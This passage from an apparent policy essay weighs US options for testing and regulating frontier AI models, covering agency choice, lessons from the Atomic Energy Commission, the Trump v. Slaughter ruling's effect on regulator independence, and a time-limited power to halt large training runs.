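CAISI seems the best choice to lead on testing, with help from other agencies. The NSA could assess models' hacking skills and the Energy Department their knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computers. The enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. That is much more than CAISI's current budget, but the secure computers would let it test models that a foreign government might try to steal.

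For licensing, BIS has the most relevant experience because it already handles applications, investigates violations and imposes penalties. Naming it to lead voluntary testing would be risky, though, because developers would be showing their models' weaknesses to the bureau that switched off Fable 5 and might show as little as possible.

### Promotion and regulation in one agency

Another problem with both CAISI and BIS is that they belong to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission gives some support to their reasoning.

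The commission tried to keep its promotional and licensing work apart, and in 1961 it gave its regulatory staff a separate director. But the same commissioners still oversaw both, and they wanted the industry to succeed. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems that were supposed to stop a damaged reactor from melting. Critics asked why the commission had not taken those doubts more seriously.

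Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate energy research agency, which joined the Energy Department in 1977, took over development. The conflict of purpose was one reason for the change. Another was that, after the oil embargo of 1973, Richard Nixon and then Gerald Ford wanted an agency that would develop many kinds of energy.

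The split did not immediately change how the regulators behaved, partly because most of them had come from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. This suggests Congress should separate promoting AI from regulating it before an agency's habits form. It also counts against making the Energy Department the licensor, since the department descends from the half of the commission that promoted nuclear power and now partners with AI companies.

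But an official can favour an industry without a formal duty to promote it. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are supposed to assess AI's risks, but its chairman, Jay Clayton, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Moving CAISI to another department would not protect it from a White House that prioritises being first.

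### How independent can a commission be?

Congress used to protect some regulators from the White House by letting the president fire their leaders only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because they did not share his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the limit on firing commissioners was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits.

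The majority reasoned that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. An AI licensing commission would do most of this, so a president could almost certainly fire its members at will. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, but a new AI regulator would have no similar history to rely on.

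A body that only tests models has a better chance of independence. The Court accepted that an agency with no executive power might fall outside its rule, and it did not define exactly where that power begins. Congress could therefore try to protect a chief evaluator from dismissal while letting an official whom the president controls decide whether to stop a model or a training run. This would fit Rasser's view that evaluation and authority are separate problems. A court might still strike down the protection if the official had to follow the evaluator's findings.

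Rasser also recommended fixed, staggered terms for the leaders of his proposed agency. Congress can still set such terms, but they would no longer prevent a president from dismissing a leader early if the agency has binding powers. His requirements for written findings and secure funding would be more useful, because they do not depend on protecting leaders from dismissal.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of a commission's members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes for any decision, the three members from the president's party could not punish a disfavoured company by themselves. But if the president fired the other two, the remaining three could not act at all. No developer could then start a new training run under a licensing law, and a commission that only had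 the power to stop dangerous runs could not use it.

### A lead agency with an end date

A president can act now and Congress probably will not for some time, so one realistic design is an order that names the commerce secretary as lead until the end of 2028. The secretary would work through CAISI to coordinate other agencies, test models with their developers' agreement and publish a report every six months. The order would bar officials from making testing a condition of training or release.

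Suppose a developer lets CAISI test a checkpoint halfway through the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the model is good at breaking into hospital networks. CAISI could advise the developer to tighten its security, and CISA could warn hospitals months before the model's release. Congress would get a public record of what the tests found and how the developer responded. But if the developer continued without better security, the government could not stop the run.

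The main risks are that the arrangement gives false reassurance and that it turns into de facto licensing anyway. Officials might follow the order in writing but hint at export controls in private. Publishing each request to delay a model, with the reasons, would make such pressure harder to hide. The end date is also weak, because any president could extend it by signing another order. Congress could make it firmer by passing a spending law that bars funding for the arrangement after 2028.

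### A temporary power to stop a run

The other realistic design is a short statute that lets one Senate-confirmed official stop a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that expires after two years unless Congress renews it. Developers would not need permission to start a run. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no end date and comes with a large regulatory system.

Congress could adapt a timetable that Rasser has proposed for finished models. The agency would spend up to 72 hours checking a specific claim of danger and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the order would lapse.

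A 30-day stop would add almost a third to the 98-day schedule of the trillion-parameter run, and the idle chips would cost about $26 million at 2024 rental prices. That loss is small compared with a catastrophe, but it would seriously penalize a company that has done nothing wrong, so the statute should provide prompt court review.

The official would also need to know that the run existed, so the statute would have to require developers to report large runs. A dishonest developer could still hide one. Acting quickly also depends on preparation. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because his agency would already have results from routine tests to check a new claim against. If Congress granted the emergency power without an experienced testing body in place, the official would have to trust either the developer or its accuser, much as the commerce secretary apparently did in June.

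The statute's greatest danger is political misuse. After *Slaughter*, a president could fire an official who refused to stop a rival's training run or insisted on stopping an ally's. Requiring the independent finding before an order could last more than a few days would reduce that danger, though it would slow the process somewhat.

Trump would probably veto such a law today, though he might accept one after a serious incident. Congress would then write it in a hurry and might grant a much broader power than needed. The expiry date would force members to review it. If they let it lapse, a developer under a stop order could resume training the next day, so the law would need a clause keeping existing orders in force until their own deadlines.
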